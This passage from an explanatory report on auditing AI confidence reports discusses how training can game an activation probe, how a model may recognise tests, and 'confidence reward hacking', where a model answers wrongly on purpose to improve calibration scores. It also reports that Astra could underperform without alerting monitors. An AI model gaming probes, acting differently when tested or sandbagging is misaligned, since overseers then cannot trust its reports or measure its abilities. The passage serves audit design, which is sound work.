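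Training can reduce the penalty just as fast by raising the probe's estimate as by lowering the report. To raise the estimate, it only has to move the activations $h$ along the single direction $w$. The thousands of other directions can stay unchanged, and some may still encode that the answer is doubtful. The model would then still report 90%, and the probe's estimate would match. Blocking the gradient through $h$ prevents training from raising the estimate directly, but weight changes that alter the report can still shift the activations.

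This argument is based on the form of the penalty, not on an experiment with confidence reports. Developers take a similar risk seriously in models' written reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that its training did not put significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning text, and it is looking for training methods that make models easier to monitor without encouraging them to hide things.

It is safer to train on correctness labels and use the probe only for the audit. After training, the auditor can fit a new probe to the model's activations and compare it with the old one. If the new probe reads 40% where the old one reads 90%, the signal has moved. The cause may be harmless, since any training can shift activations, but the old probe no longer works.

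### Questions without known answers

Users often ask questions that have no answer key. A common substitute is to sample several answers and check whether they agree, but this fails when a model repeats the same mistake. Meyer and colleagues sampled three more answers to each trivia question. For four of DeepSeek's nine mistakes and two of Claude's eight, all three samples matched the original wrong answer.

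Another substitute is a second model that judges the answers. In the same study, DeepSeek wrote 100 biographical claims, and Claude Sonnet 5 checked them against Wikipedia. Claude marked 20 as contradicted, but the researchers reviewed those 20 and overturned 15. An audit based on Claude's verdicts would have counted four times as many false claims as there were. For another 12 claims, the article didn't contain enough evidence either way.

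Consistency tests, like the one that compares a model's stated confidence with its decisions to skip questions, don't require knowing the correct answers. They can expose bad confidence reports, but passing them doesn't show that the reports are good, because a model that reports 70% on everything can pass. The remaining option is to extrapolate from questions with known answers, which is risky because calibration has transferred to new tasks less well than ranking has.

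### Models that recognize a test

All of these methods rely on the model behaving the same way in the audit as in ordinary use. A trivia question followed by a request for a percentage is easy to recognize as a test. OpenAI found signs in Astra's reasoning that the model suspected it was being tested in 9.6% of simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In deception tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, the rate was 41% to 51%, depending on how much reasoning Astra could use. An audit made only of obvious tests couldn't rule out that a model reports its confidence more carefully when it suspects a test, though these results aren't evidence that it does.

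OpenAI's simulation suggests a partial remedy. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had the new model write that turn. When another model had to pick the real version from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing. An auditor could use the same method to collect statements such as "I'm confident this fixes the bug" and then check whether the fix works. The auditor would need the developer's logs and tasks whose outcomes can be checked.

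### Calibration achieved by failing on purpose

A model can also make its confidence accurate by changing its answers. In confidence reward hacking, a model answers wrongly on purpose and states low confidence because this earns a higher reward for calibration. Suppose Model C from the first section does this on its 40 hard questions, 16 of which it used to get right, and reports 0% confidence on each. Its confidence would be accurate, but it would have lost those 16 correct answers.

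| Model C | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts | 70% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| Failing on purpose on the hard questions | 54% | 0 | 0.05 | 0.93 |

The confidence measures stay perfect or improve, and the problem shows up only in accuracy. An audit of confidence therefore has to test accuracy too and compare the result with a baseline, such as the model's score before confidence training or its score on the same questions when it isn't asked for its confidence.

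That comparison is uninformative if the model fails on purpose in both conditions. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform in tests, it seemed able to do so without alerting monitors built to detect deliberate underperformance. Anthropic reviewed 800 transcripts from its own tests of dangerous capabilities and found no sign that Mythos 5.1 had underperformed on purpose without being told to. An auditor with access to the weights could also train a probe to pick out the right option and run it on the questions the model fails. If the probe often picks the right option on those questions and a classifier that sees only the text does not, the model may contain information that its answers don't reflect.
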